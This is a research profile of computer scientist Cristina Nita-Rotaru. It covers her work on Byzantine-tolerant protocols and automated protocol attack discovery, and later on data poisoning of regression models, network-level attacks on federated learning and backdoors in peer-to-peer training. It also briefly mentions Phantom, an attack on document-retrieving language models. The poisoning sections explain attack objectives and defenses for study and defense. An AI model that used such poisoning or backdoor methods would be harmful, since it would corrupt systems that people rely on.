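# Cristina Nita-Rotaru: from distributed systems security to adversarial machine learning

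## Education, university posts and doctoral research

Cristina Nita-Rotaru is a professor of computer science at Northeastern University in Boston. She first studied how networks and distributed systems can keep working when some of their participants are malicious, and later also studied how attackers corrupt machine learning systems. On her website, she lists her research topics as resilient network protocols and distributed systems, adversarial testing, formal verification, blockchains and trustworthy AI.

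A distributed system consists of several computers that cooperate over a network to provide one service. Webmail, online shops and banks depend on such systems, which copy data across several machines so that the service survives the loss of one. The copies have to agree. Nita-Rotaru explained to Singer (2015), in *The brave new world of computer security*, that an online shop must guarantee that two customers do not buy the same object and that each pays only once. She also told Singer a story she uses in teaching, in which a computer locked in a safe is secure but useless. Useful computers have to communicate with each other, which gives attackers a way in.

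In a Byzantine failure, a participant may behave arbitrarily, including lying or sending different messages to different parties. This is harder to handle than a crash, in which a computer just stops responding. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Any claim that a system is secure depends on one, because a protocol that stops an eavesdropper may still fail against a dishonest member of the group. A poisoning attack corrupts a model's training data or, in retrieval systems, the documents it retrieves.

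### Degrees and posts

Nita-Rotaru earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Politehnica University of Bucharest in 1995 and a master's there in 1996. She writes in a profile on the website of Purdue University's security center that a TEMPUS scholarship let her complete her undergraduate thesis at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy. She earned a second master's degree in 2000 and a doctorate in 2003, both from Johns Hopkins University. Her adviser was Yair Amir, a distributed systems researcher who helped design the Spread messaging toolkit, on which she built her thesis. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (the US military's research funder), the National Security Agency and the Johns Hopkins Information Security Institute funded the work.

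Nita-Rotaru taught at Purdue University in Indiana from 2003 to 2015, according to *Schmidt Family Distinguished Talk* (2023), William & Mary's biography for a lecture she gave that October. In 2006 she received the National Science Foundation's CAREER award, a grant for junior faculty. She was an assistant director of CERIAS, Purdue's Center for Education and Research in Information Assurance and Security, from 2011 to 2013. She also founded Purdue's Dependable and Secure Distributed Systems Laboratory, according to her Purdue page, *Cristina Nita-Rotaru*. After she left, Purdue kept her on as an adjunct professor.

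Northeastern hired her in 2015 as an associate professor. Singer's October 2015 article calls her "a new professor", probably in the everyday sense of a university teacher, but the caption to its photograph, dated September 10, gives her formal rank. She was a full professor by the time of the 2023 biography.

According to William & Mary, Nita-Rotaru was Northeastern's associate dean of faculty from 2017 to 2020. Two undated Northeastern pages still give her that title: *Christina Nita-Rotaru*, a listing of experts for journalists that misspells her first name, and *Cristina Nita-Rotaru*, her older faculty page. The faculty page is out of date, since it lists as current two journal editorships that ended in 2016 and 2017. Northeastern's current faculty list, in *Cybersecurity and Privacy at Khoury College of Computer Sciences*, does not give her the title, so this report uses the 2017–2020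 dates.

The Khoury faculty list calls her executive director of Northeastern's Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute, which she also helped found as a member. Northeastern University's *Northeastern recruits top cybersecurity expert from Google to lead new institute* announced that John Manferdelli, an engineering director at Google, would run it, so she was not its first head. No source gives the year she was appointed. Northeastern University's *About CPI*, on the institute's own site, lists her title without a starting date, and her individual profile there, Northeastern University's *Cristina Nita-Rotaru*, mentions only that she is a founding member. The 2023 biography omits the directorship, but it also omits the institute, so this is weak evidence that she had not yet started. The Khoury list shares a page with awards and papers from 2025, which means that she held the post in 2025 or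 later.

At Northeastern, Nita-Rotaru leads the Network and Distributed Systems Security Laboratory (NDS2). Alina Oprea, her main collaborator on machine learning, is its co-director, according to the university's page on Oprea. Nita-Rotaru was an associate editor of six journals at various times between 2008 and 2017. As of October 2023, she chaired the steering committee of the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, a leading security conference.

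### Secure Spread: a key that everyone helps to make

Her doctoral thesis was on group communication systems, which deliver messages to every member of a group in an agreed order and give each member a current list of the others. Conferencing tools and replicated databases can run on them. The thesis resulted in Secure Spread, which added encryption to one such system, Spread.

The first paper on the system, *Secure Group Communication in Asynchronous Networks with Failures* (Amir, Ateniese and colleagues, 2000), explains why the group needs a single shared key. Public-key encryption works without a shared secret, but it takes orders of magnitude more computation than conventional encryption, which makes it impractical for bulk data. If a sender instead shared a separate secret with each of the other members, it would have to encrypt every message n − 1 times in a group of n, rather than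 once with a common key.

Secure Spread produces that key with a contributory method, in which every member supplies a secret share. A fixed server would be an obvious target, and members who lost contact with it could not get the key. The contributory method extends Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard technique for two parties. Both parties know a large prime p and a number g. One picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p), while the other picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each raises the number it receives to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. An eavesdropper who sees both transmitted numbers has no practical way to compute this result.

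For n members with secret shares N₁ to Nₙ, the group key is

K = g^(N₁ × N₂ × … × Nₙ) mod p.

Each member receives a partial key that contains everyone's share except its own. In a group of three, the first member gets g^(N₂ × N₃) mod p and raises it to the power N₁. The key K never crosses the network, even encrypted.

One member, the controller, has the job of distributing the partial keys. This is always the newest member, and it has no special security privileges. When newcomers arrive, the procedure runs as follows:

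1. The current controller replaces its own share with a fresh one and sends the resulting value, called a token, to the first newcomer.
2. Each newcomer adds its share to the token and passes it on. The last newcomer, which will become the controller, adds nothing yet and broadcasts the token to the whole group.
3. Every other member removes its own share from the token and sends the result to the new controller.
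4. The new controller adds its share to each of these values and broadcasts the whole set of partial keys.
5. Each member combines its partial key with its own share and obtains K.

The fresh share in step 1 changes the group key, so a new member cannot decrypt traffic they recorded before joining. The key must also change when someone leaves, or the former member could keep reading the group's messages. The controller therefore deletes that member's partial key, changes its own share, updates the remaining partial keys and broadcasts them. The departed member cannot compute the new key from this broadcast.

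The Secure Spread team took this exchange from Cliques, a group key management project that Gene Tsudik, one of Nita-Rotaru's coauthors, had developed with two other researchers. The team added a way to make the exchange work despite network failures.

### When the network splits in the middle of a change

If the connection breaks during step 3, the controller is left waiting for values from every member, including some it can no longer reach. The original protocol could not detect that the membership had changed, so the controller would wait indefinitely and the group would have no new key. A newcomer that crashed while holding the token would cause the same deadlock. The 2000 version of Secure Spread did not solve this because it handled only changes that came one at a time.

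Amir, Kim and colleagues (2004) set out the full solution in *Secure Group Communication Using Robust Contributory Key Agreement*, after presenting parts of it at a conference in 2001. Spread already sends every reachable member an updated membership list after a split. When the members receive it, they discard the unfinished key and use a common rule to choose one member, for instance the oldest, who restarts the procedure with the members on the list. If another split interrupts this attempt, they start again. Each fragment of the network ends up with its own working key, and when the connection returns, the fragments merge and agree on a new one.

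Starting from scratch every time roughly doubles the computation for an ordinary join or departure, so the optimized version reuses the existing partial keys for simple changes and restarts fully only when one change interrupts another. Amir and colleagues proved that the restarts preserve both the secrecy of the original protocol and Spread's guarantees about message delivery. One guarantee is that a message arrives under the same membership list it was sent under, so sender and receiver always hold the same key. This requires applications to stop sending until the new list is in place.

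Amir and colleagues timed how long a group takes to establish a new key, using a local cluster of thirteen dual-processor PCs. They compared the contributory protocol with a centralized scheme in which one member chooses the key and distributes it. In a group of 20, with a 512-bit prime, admitting a member took about 142 milliseconds with the contributory protocol and 91 with the centralized one. Much of the difference came from digital signatures, since the new controller in the contributory protocol has to check a signed message from every member. The contributory protocol was faster when a member left, at about 49 milliseconds against 58, because a centralized group that loses its controller must set up new secure channels to everyone. The researchers had strengthened the centralized scheme to give equivalent security, and a weaker version would have been faster. The results are a limited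 guide to performance on long-distance networks, where each extra round of messages adds more delay.

The fairly narrow threat model covered outsiders, including former and future members, who eavesdrop on, inject, delete, delay or alter messages. It excluded Byzantine failures, attacks by current members and attempts to shut the service down. The stated reason for ignoring insiders was that a malicious member can always give the key to someone else. That is a good argument for secrecy, but it does not address a member who sends bad values to obstruct the key agreement.

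The software was publicly available. Amir, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues list releases from November 2000 to September 2002 on *Secure Spread*, the project's page at Johns Hopkins. Version 2.0 added four key agreement protocols, but only the original protocol could handle interrupted changes.

### Where to put the security: clients or servers

Spread has a small number of servers, each handling messages for many client programs. The thesis compared two ways of adding security to it. In the layered architecture, the clients agree on keys among themselves and the servers carry encrypted messages. In the integrated architecture, the servers do the cryptographic work.

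The integrated design is faster because it needs less modular exponentiation, the arithmetic at the core of the key exchange. In the tests of 2000, this arithmetic took 88% of the processor time for a join in a group of fifteen. A layered system repeats it in every group whenever anyone joins or leaves. In an integrated system, the servers can protect the traffic of all groups with one key of their own and change it only when a server fails or the connections between servers change. This happens rarely, since servers run for long periods and seldom lose contact with each other. In *Scaling Secure Group Communication Systems*, a conference paper from April 2003, Amir, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues proposed several integrated designs and found in experiments that they scaled better than the layered one.

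The faster, integrated system requires users to trust the servers more. In the layered system, users rely on the servers to deliver messages in the right order and report the membership correctly, but the servers cannot read the messages. The 2000 paper gives the example of a company whose employees trust the system administrator to keep the network running but would rather the administrator did not read their messages. The integrated system does not give them that protection. A stolen key also does more damage there, because the servers share a key whose loss exposes every group's messages until they replace it, while a key stolen from a layered group exposes only that group's messages. The integrated system also needs separate protection for the link between each client and its server.

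The integrated design benefits administrators, who can check users' identities as they connect and enforce one security policy for everybody. Amir and colleagues considered both approaches useful. In practice, the choice depends on whether users trust the people who run the system.

At Johns Hopkins, Nita-Rotaru also worked with Giuseppe Ateniese, a coauthor of the first Secure Spread paper, to design a certified email system that involves a trusted third party only if the sender and recipient have a dispute. She also helped design a routing protocol for wireless networks that withstands Byzantine failures, which Secure Spread did not cover. The abstract in Johns Hopkins University's *Publications* describes these failures as nodes dropping, modifying or misrouting packets sent by others, alone or in collusion.

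## Network protocols built and tested against malicious participants

Secure Spread's threat model excluded attacks by current group members. Much of Nita-Rotaru's work at Purdue dealt with such insiders, computers that hold valid keys but misbehave. Authentication does not stop them, because a compromised computer can still prove its identity. Her group designed protocols that keep working when some participants are malicious, and built tools that search existing protocols for weaknesses.

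### ODSBR: finding the link that loses packets

An ad hoc wireless network has no base stations. Devices forward each other's packets, which suits rescue teams and armies but lets a compromised device drop packets instead. *An On-Demand Secure Routing Protocol Resilient to Byzantine Failures* (Awerbuch, Holmer and colleagues, 2002) describes the first version of the routing protocol that Nita-Rotaru helped design at Johns Hopkins. Reza Curtmola, also at Johns Hopkins, joined the team for the full version, presented in *ODSBR* (Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues).

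In ODSBR, the destination acknowledges every packet it receives, and the source counts the missing acknowledgments. When losses pass a threshold, the source starts a binary search for the fault. Take a path of eight links, with seven devices between the source and the destination, and suppose that device 3 starts dropping data:

1. The source asks device 4, halfway along, to acknowledge packets as well. Nothing comes back from it, so the fault lies in the first four links.
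2. The source adds device 2, which answers. The fault lies between devices 2 and 4.
3. The source adds device 3. If device 3 stays silent, the source blames the link between devices 2 and 3. If it answers but still drops the data, the source blames the link between devices 3 and 4.

Searching a path of eight links takes three halvings because log₂ 8 = 3, and a path of sixteen would take four. The search advances only while losses stay above the threshold, so an attacker can stop it by causing fewer losses, which also ends most of the damage. The source puts its requests inside the data packets, so an attacker cannot discard the requests without also discarding the data.

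ODSBR blames a link rather than a device because the source cannot tell which end of the link is at fault. In the example, device 3 may be dropping packets, or device 2 may be failing to pass them on. Attackers can make ODSBR blame their own links but not links between honest devices.

Each time the source attributes packet loss to a link, it doubles that link's weight, and it chooses the path with the lowest total weight. If every link starts at 1, a four-link path with one link penalized three times weighs 3 + 8 = 11, so the source would choose an honest path of up to ten links instead. Because interference and movement also cause losses, a penalized link's weight can return to normal. With a loss threshold of 10% and one suspect link, this takes 300 successful deliveries after a search that lost 30 packets.

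Awerbuch and colleagues proved a limit on the total damage:

q⁻ − ρq⁺ ≤ b × kN × (log₂ n)²

Here q⁻ is the number of packets lost, q⁺ the number delivered and ρ the tolerated loss rate. The network has N devices, k of them malicious, n is the length of the longest honest path, and b is the number of losses that counts as a fault. The limit is loose, since with 60 devices, 10 of them malicious, 10 losses per fault and paths of up to eight links, it is 54,000 packets, compared with about 14,700 sent in a whole run of the team's simulations. The proof rules out unlimited damage by attackers in the long run, but evidence of everyday performance has to come from the simulations.

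Those simulations placed 50 honest devices and up to 10 attackers in a square kilometer, and compared ODSBR with AODV, a well-known routing protocol without such defenses. When ten scattered attackers simply dropped data, AODV's delivery rate fell to about 70%, while ODSBR still delivered about 95% if the devices moved slowly. When the attackers also forwarded route requests faster than honest devices, which put the attackers on more routes, AODV's rate fell to about 40%, while ODSBR's stayed above 90% at low speeds. In the worst case, five coordinated attackers covered almost the whole area, and delivery dropped to 20% with AODV and 60% with ODSBR.

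The simulated version had every device on the path acknowledge packets at once instead of using the binary search. This is simpler and adds little overhead on short paths, but the results therefore support the general approach more than the search itself. ODSBR needs an authority that issues keys, an honest source and destination, and at least one honest path between them. It does not address radio jamming. The protection adds traffic because the network floods both route requests and replies, and the destination acknowledges every packet.

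Curtmola and Nita-Rotaru continued to work together on wireless networks. With *BSMR*, they addressed colluding insiders in multicast, where one sender reaches many receivers.

### Steward: agreement among distant servers

Steward is a system that keeps copies of a service consistent across several distant sites. The servers must all apply updates in the same order, even if some of them send false information. Nita-Rotaru built Steward with a team that included her former adviser Yair Amir and Danny Dolev of the Hebrew University.

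Tolerating f Byzantine servers requires 3f + 1 servers in total. Suppose f = 1 and there are only three servers, A, B and L, of which L is malicious. The system cannot wait for all three to reply, because L may never answer, so it has to act on two replies. L can then tell A that one withdrawal from a bank account came first and tell B that another did. A and L form one group of two, B and L form another, and the two groups approve conflicting orders.

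With four servers, at most one of them malicious, the system can wait for three replies. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, so at least one shared server follows the protocol and will not approve two conflicting orders. In general, a system that tolerates f malicious servers out of n acts on n − f replies, and any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f servers. That number must exceed f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. If servers can only crash, 2f + 1 are enough.

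Conventional Byzantine protocols apply this rule to all servers at once, which requires many messages over slow long-distance connections. In *Scaling Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication to Wide Area Networks* (2006), Amir, Danilov and colleagues instead put 3f + 1 servers at each site. The servers at a site first agree among themselves, then sign the result with a threshold signature, a digital signature that here requires 2f + 1 of them to cooperate. Since f malicious servers cannot produce the signature alone, other sites can treat the whole site as one participant that might crash or lose its connection but will not act maliciously. A simpler protocol, which needs only a majority of sites, handles communication between them. Long-distance traffic then grows with the square of the number of sites rather than of servers. For 80 servers at five sites, those squares are 25 for sites and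 6,400 for servers.

The team compared Steward with BFT, an established protocol without the grouping by site. They used five sites with a delay of 50 milliseconds between them and measured the highest number of updates per second:

| Capacity of long-distance links | Steward | BFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 84 | about 58 |
| 5 Mbps | 84 | about 26 |
| 2.5 Mbps | 84 | about 6 |

The gain ranged from about 1.4 times to 14 times. Signature processing time limited Steward's speed, so slower links made no difference in this range. Read-only queries took about 3 milliseconds in Steward, because a site can answer them alone, compared with 105 milliseconds in BFT. Protection against lying participants still slowed updates. On an emulated US network, Steward processed 51 updates per second, while a standard method that tolerates only crashes reached up to 76.

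Steward also needs far more hardware. The test system represented 80 servers, 16 at each site, while BFT used 16 in all. Both could tolerate any five malicious servers, and Steward could tolerate five at every site. A sixth malicious server at one site would remove Steward's guarantee of consistency, even if the other sites had none. The servers at a site should therefore run different software, so that one flaw does not expose them all. The measurements came from a cluster of twenty computers, four of which each imitated an entire site, and excluded the time for writing to disk.

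The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency also had a team attack Steward with full access to its source code and control of f servers at each site. No attack succeeded under the rules, which counted attacks that stopped the system or made its copies inconsistent, but not attacks that only slowed it down. Nita-Rotaru kept collaborating with Amir and lists a joint 2016 paper on intrusion-tolerant networks.

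### False reports in network coordinate systems

Some weaknesses lie in the information that participants exchange. File-sharing and video programs work better if each computer knows which others it can reach quickly, but measuring the delay to every other computer creates a lot of traffic. A network coordinate system avoids this by giving each computer a position on an imaginary map, where the distance between two computers predicts the delay between them. Each computer works out its position by measuring the delays to a small reference set of other computers and using the positions they report.

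In *On the Accuracy of Decentralized Virtual Coordinate Systems in Adversarial Networks* (2007), David Zage and Nita-Rotaru studied what happens when members of the reference set are malicious. They simulated Vivaldi, a well-known coordinate system, using measured delays among 1,740 internet hosts. Attackers could use false positions and delayed replies to push a victim away from its correct position, keep it from reaching that position or make it move around without settling. With 30% of the computers malicious, the error in one victim's predicted delays rose from 10 milliseconds to 60 when the attackers held it in place and to 70 when they pushed it away. The damage spreads, because a misplaced honest computer passes its wrong position on to others. Zage completed a doctorate in Nita-Rotaru's laboratory in 2010, according to NDS2's list of theses.

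As a defense, each computer discards reports that look unusual compared with recent reports from the rest of its reference set and with the sender's own history. The filter considers several measures together, so a computer that claims a very small error but keeps changing its position looks suspicious. The filter adds no traffic, and it brought the victim's error down to 11 milliseconds. The system-wide median error was 22 milliseconds with 30% attackers, compared with 16 without any. The filter's false positive rate was 11% to 21% in these tests, which Zage and Nita-Rotaru considered acceptable for a service that runs for a long time.

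The defense weakens when colluding attackers make up more than about 30% of a reference set, or roughly 20 of its 64 computers. If 30% of all computers are malicious, a reference set has about a 35% chance of reaching that level. In a smaller network of 90 computers, the chance was 67%, and the median error doubled from 18 to 36 milliseconds despite the filter.

Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues soon exposed a more basic problem with an attack called Frog-Boiling, which defeats defenses of this type. One of them, Yongdae Kim, had worked with Nita-Rotaru on Secure Spread. The name comes from the fable of a frog that does not notice its water slowly heating. An attacker who changes reports a little at a time never looks unusual, and each accepted report shifts what the filter treats as normal. The 2007 results therefore hold for the attacks in the simulations but not for an attacker who adapts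 to the filter.

Nita-Rotaru's group responded with another defense in *Securing Virtual Coordinates by Enforcing Physical Laws* (Seibert, Becker and colleagues, 2012). The paper described the earlier defenses as machine learning, since they learned good behavior over time, and instead used physical laws as the standard for good behavior. This suits Vivaldi, which treats computers as if springs connected them. The laws are fixed, so attackers cannot retrain them. Years before her main work on machine learning, Nita-Rotaru had thus encountered a learned defense that attackers could corrupt through its data.

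### Searching existing protocols for attacks

Each design above defends against attacks the researchers anticipated. From about 2012, Nita-Rotaru's group also automated the search for attacks, starting with Gatling and Turret, two tools for distributed systems. Samuel Jero and Hyojeong Lee then worked with her on SNAKE, a tool for transport protocols. These protocols set up connections between computers and deliver data over them. The best known, TCP, carries much of the internet's traffic.

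SNAKE uses a protocol's states to choose which attacks to try, because trying every change on every packet would take far too long. TCP, for example, has separate states for opening a connection, exchanging data and closing the connection, and a forged packet that does nothing in one state may break the connection in another. A tester therefore has to choose when to interfere as well as how. A program should treat packets of the same type in the same state alike, so SNAKE can test 10,000 data packets in one state as one case.

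The SNAKE paper, *Leveraging State Information for Automated Attack Discovery in Transport Protocol Implementations*, won the best paper award at a conference on dependable systems in June 2015. This kind of testing examines real programs, so a successful attack is direct evidence of a flaw, but finding no attack is much weaker evidence of safety because the flaw may need a combination the tool never tried. Jero continued this work in a Purdue doctoral thesis, *Analysis and Automated Discovery of Attacks in Transport Protocols* (2018), which Nita-Rotaru co-supervised after her move to Northeastern. Jero and Nita-Rotaru also co-wrote, with others, a 2018 paper on attacks against TCP's congestion control, which decides how fast to send data. The paper won a distinguished paper award.

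Also in 2015, Jero and Nita-Rotaru published *How Secure and Quick is QUIC?* with Robert Lychev and Alexandra Boldyreva. The paper combined provable security with a performance analysis of QUIC, a transport protocol that Google developed to make encrypted connections faster. A security proof can rule out every attack within its threat model, which testing cannot do, but it does not cover attackers outside that model or mistakes in the software. The paper won a 2016 Applied Networking Research Prize from the Internet Research Task Force, a research body linked to the group that writes internet standards. A second QUIC paper, which measured the protocol's performance, earned Nita-Rotaru and her coauthors another in 2018.

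Nita-Rotaru continued her protocol research after she began publishing on attacks against machine learning. Much of it used formal methods, which describe a protocol as a mathematical model and use software to check the model's behavior. Her main collaborator on this work was Max von Hippel. They published a paper on generating attackers automatically in 2020 and one on extracting a protocol's states from its written specification in 2022. The 2022 work could help with tools like SNAKE, which need those states before they can start. In 2024 they published a formal analysis of GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages among peers, some of whom may misbehave.

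The same year, Jacob Ginesin, von Hippel, Evan Defloor, Nita-Rotaru and Michael Tüxen published *A Formal Analysis of SCTP: Attack Synthesis and Patch Verification*. SCTP is a transport protocol that can keep a connection going over several network addresses. In attack synthesis, software looks for a sequence of attacker actions that makes a formal model of the protocol break a stated rule, such as that two honest computers can always finish opening a connection. In patch verification, software checks whether a proposed correction removes the attack from the model. An attack found this way can reveal a design fault, which every program that follows the specification would share. If the software finds no attack, that result applies only to the rules and attackers the researchers modeled, and a program may still depart from the design. The paper won an Applied Networking Research Prize in 2025,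 seven years after Nita-Rotaru's first major paper on poisoning attacks.

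## Poisoning experiments and the collaboration with Alina Oprea

Nita-Rotaru first used machine learning as a tool in her research. Her website lists a 2012 paper on ranking the risks of Android apps with probabilistic models and a 2013 paper on automatically inferring problems from network trouble tickets, the reports that staff file when equipment fails. She turned to attacks on machine learning itself in November 2014, while still at Purdue, with *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*. She wrote it with Andrew Newell, Luojie Xiang and Rahul Potharaju, who had also coauthored the two earlier papers. The paper deals with attacks on software that judges whether a text is favorable or unfavorable. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them.

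Alina Oprea, Nita-Rotaru's main collaborator in this field, came to Northeastern in 2016 after nine years at RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company. Oprea has a degree in mathematics and computer science from the University of Bucharest and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University. According to Northeastern University, she worked on cloud security, applied cryptography and security analytics at RSA. In 2011 she received *Technology Review*'s TR35 award for her cloud security research. Oprea already used machine learning to predict what attackers would do, and Nita-Rotaru knew how attackers could interfere with a network. Oprea has also published many papers without Nita-Rotaru on attacks against machine learning.

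### Poisoning a regression model

Nita-Rotaru and Oprea's first joint paper, *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018), was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression. Matthew Jagielski was at Northeastern, and the team also included Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari and Chang Liu and Bo Li of the University of California, Berkeley. Biggio had pioneered optimized poisoning in 2012 with an attack on a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories.

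Linear regression predicts a number, such as a price, from a weighted sum of known facts. Training chooses the weights that minimize the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and true values. Some versions add a penalty for large weights. The experiments mainly targeted the two most popular of these, ridge regression and LASSO.

The attacker in the threat model wants to make predictions worse on all inputs. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. A black-box attacker knows the algorithm but uses a substitute data set. Either can add false records whose values lie within the normal range. In the tests, false records made up 4% to 20% of the training set, since an attacker poisoning crowdsourced data, for example, would control only a small share of the contributors.

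The team wrote the attack as an optimization problem with two levels:

choose D_p to maximize W(D′, θ*), where θ* minimizes L(D ∪ D_p, θ).

The inner level is ordinary training. D is the genuine data, D_p the false records, and θ* the weights that minimize the training loss L on both together. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the false records to maximize W, the trained model's error on clean data D′. Changing a false record also changes the trained model, so the two levels can't be solved separately. The team's algorithm therefore alternates between adjusting the records and retraining until the error stops growing.

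Earlier attacks on classifiers fixed the label of each false record at the start. In regression the label is a number, so the new optimized attack could adjust that too. It produced up to 6.83 times the error of an attack adapted from classification. The team also tried a much simpler attack that needed only basic statistics about the data. It usually did less damage, but on the house data it took about a tenth of a second, compared with 337 seconds or more for the optimized attack.

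The models in the experiments predicted patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans from the Lending Club platform, and house sale prices. The team took 1,400 records from each of the three datasets, used a third of them for training and averaged the results over five runs.

In the worst case, the attack multiplied the mean squared error by 155.7. It did less damage on the loan data, which a linear model fitted poorly even before the attack. With 20% false records and LASSO, the predicted warfarin dose changed by at least 93.49% for three quarters of the patients, at least 139.31% for half, and at least 358.89% for a tenth. The results table shows that 93.49% is the 25th percentile of the changes, although the paper's introduction calls it an average. The experiment used stored records and did not include a doctor who might have questioned the predicted doses.

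### TRIM and stealthier attacks

The same paper introduced a defense called TRIM, which trains the model only on the records that fit it best. For a training set with n genuine records and p false ones, it works as follows:

1. TRIM picks n records at random and fits a model to them.
2. It calculates every record's residual, the gap between the true and predicted values, and keeps the n records with the smallest residuals.
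3. It fits a new model to those records and returns to step 2, until the error stops falling.

An invented example shows why trimming helps. Five genuine points lie on the line y = x, at x = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and an attacker adds a false point at (1, 0). The least-squares line fitted to all six is y = 0.125 + 0.5x, so the false point cuts the slope from 1 to 0.5. It also has the largest residual, 0.625 compared with 0.375 for the next largest, and removing it restores y = x.

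TRIM starts from a random selection, however, and one of the six possible starts fails in this example. If the first five points leave out (1, 1), the fitted line is y = 0.2 + 0.2x. The genuine point (1, 1) then has a residual of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the false point, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops. Jagielski and colleagues proved that TRIM always stops, but not that it always finds the best selection. If it does find the best one, they proved that

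error on (1 − α)n of the genuine records ≤ (1 + α/(1 − α)) × the clean model's training loss,

where α = p/n. With one false record for every five genuine ones, α is 0.2 and the factor is 1.25.

In the tests, TRIM did better than this limit. For ridge regression and LASSO, it kept the error within 1% of the clean model's in every case, and on the house data it took 0.02 seconds. Standard methods for handling outliers did much worse. Huber regression's error was more than three times that of an undefended ridge model. These methods detect unusual records, but many of the false records resembled genuine ones. TRIM's main practical weakness is that it requires the number of false records as an input.

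These results come from attacks that aimed only for maximum damage. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argued that a real attacker would also try to avoid detection, since a defender who notices the poisoning can discard the data. Their attack maximizes

c × error − (1 − c) × risk of detection,

where the attacker sets c between 0 and 1. A low value keeps the false records close to the genuine ones. The attacker does not need to know which defense is in use.

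Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested TRIM and two other defenses on four real data sets, including the Lending Club loans. When c was 0.1, most of the defenses made the model perform worse than it did with no defense. In a synthetic example, TRIM rejected several genuine records and none of the false ones. Each stealthy record does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. The researchers consider it realistic for an attacker to supply that many because sensors often come from just a few suppliers, and a flaw in one device may expose many others.

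The 2026 results are consistent with the theorem about TRIM, which does not cover all genuine records and gives a weaker guarantee as the number of false ones grows. With one false record for every two genuine ones, the factor rises to 2 and the limit covers only half of the genuine data. TRIM remains useful against attacks that push false records far from the fitted line but, like the earlier filter for network coordinates, is much weaker against an attacker who stays close to normal.

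### Attacks that transfer between models

Attackers often cannot see the model they are targeting, so they have to prepare the attack on a substitute. In the 2018 black-box tests, the attacker knew the learning algorithm but not the training data. False records prepared on substitute data usually did about as much damage as those prepared on the real data. The main exception was ridge regression on house prices, where the optimized attack produced only 48% as much error as when it was prepared on the real data.

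*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) examines attacks that carry over from one model to another. Biggio, Jagielski, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru were among the coauthors of the paper, which appeared at USENIX Security in 2019. It covers both poisoning and evasion, in which an attacker alters the input to a trained model. Nita-Rotaru and Oprea also studied evasion in a 2019 paper on neural networks that predict a car's steering angle.

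Demontis and colleagues put poisoning and evasion attacks into one mathematical framework and found that transfer depends mainly on how vulnerable the target model is in itself and how complex the substitute model is. From these two factors they derived three measures, which they checked in experiments with linear and nonlinear classifiers. The analysis held for both kinds of attack. Keeping a model secret therefore offers limited protection if the model itself is vulnerable.

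### Dropping traffic in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model across many devices that share model updates and keep their raw data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of these devices, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates to produce the next model. Keeping the raw data on the devices protects it but prevents the server from checking it for poison. Training also depends on a network.

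The threat model in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) draws on Nita-Rotaru's earlier field. The attacker blocks updates on their way to the server, and might do so by controlling a router, jamming a wireless link or exploiting a transport protocol. The paper cites Nita-Rotaru's work with Jero on TCP as an example of exploiting a protocol. A government could use such an attack for censorship, to make a word-prediction model work badly for a minority language.

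The attack targets selected clients, because only a few may hold much data about a given group. Encryption hides the contents of clients' updates but not which clients take part in each round. The attacker can also join as an ordinary client and receive each new version of the model. If the model gets better at recognizing the target group after a round, the attacker gives every client in that round some credit. Over many rounds, the clients with the highest average credit are likely to be the ones with the most data about the group.

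The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and short texts in 14 categories. In the text experiments, 15 of the 60 clients held examples from the target category. After 70 rounds of encrypted traffic, the attacker had correctly identified an average of 11.75 of the 15. The table shows the final accuracy on one text category when the attacker blocked five clients, with and without five others sending poisoned updates.

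| Condition | Unencrypted traffic | Encrypted traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% |
| Blocking | 17% | 22% |
| Blocking, with extra sampling | 96% | 97% |
| Blocking and poisoning | 0% | 0% |
| Blocking and poisoning, with extra sampling and clipping | 94% | 95% |

The encrypted results are more relevant because Severi and colleagues expected real systems to encrypt updates. In a separate text test with encrypted traffic, blocking five selected clients cut accuracy on the target category from 53% to 6%, while blocking five random clients left it at 54%. Across the encrypted tests, overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so a server that monitored only overall accuracy could easily miss the attack.

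The attack was much weaker on handwritten digits, where the right clients were harder to identify. With encrypted traffic and 15 clients holding the target digit, blocking 15 clients reduced accuracy only from 80% to 71%.

In the main defense, the server uses the attacker's own method to identify the clients that help most with the target group, then doubles their chance of selection. The server has an advantage over an attacker who faces encrypted traffic because it can usually see each client's update separately. The extra sampling also helps a rare category when there is no attack, which explains how accuracy could end up above its original level. The server counters poisoned updates with clipping, which limits the size of any one update.

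This defense requires the server to have its own examples from the group under attack, so its operator must know which group to protect. It also failed to restore full accuracy in some of the digit tests. With unencrypted traffic and only nine clients holding the target digit, both measures together raised accuracy to 31%, compared with 66% before the combined attack. Severi and colleagues cite ODSBR among the network defenses that could complement theirs, but note that whoever runs the training often does not control the network.

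Giorgio Severi included the work in his 2024 doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*. Oprea supervised the thesis, and Nita-Rotaru served on the committee. Severi also worked with both of them on Phantom, an attack on language models that consult a collection of documents.

### Backdoors in peer-to-peer training

In her 2023 lecture at William & Mary, Nita-Rotaru presented the dropped-traffic study and work on federated learning without a central server. In this peer-to-peer setup, each computer trains its own model and averages in the updates it receives from its neighbors, so an attacker's influence depends on its position in the network.

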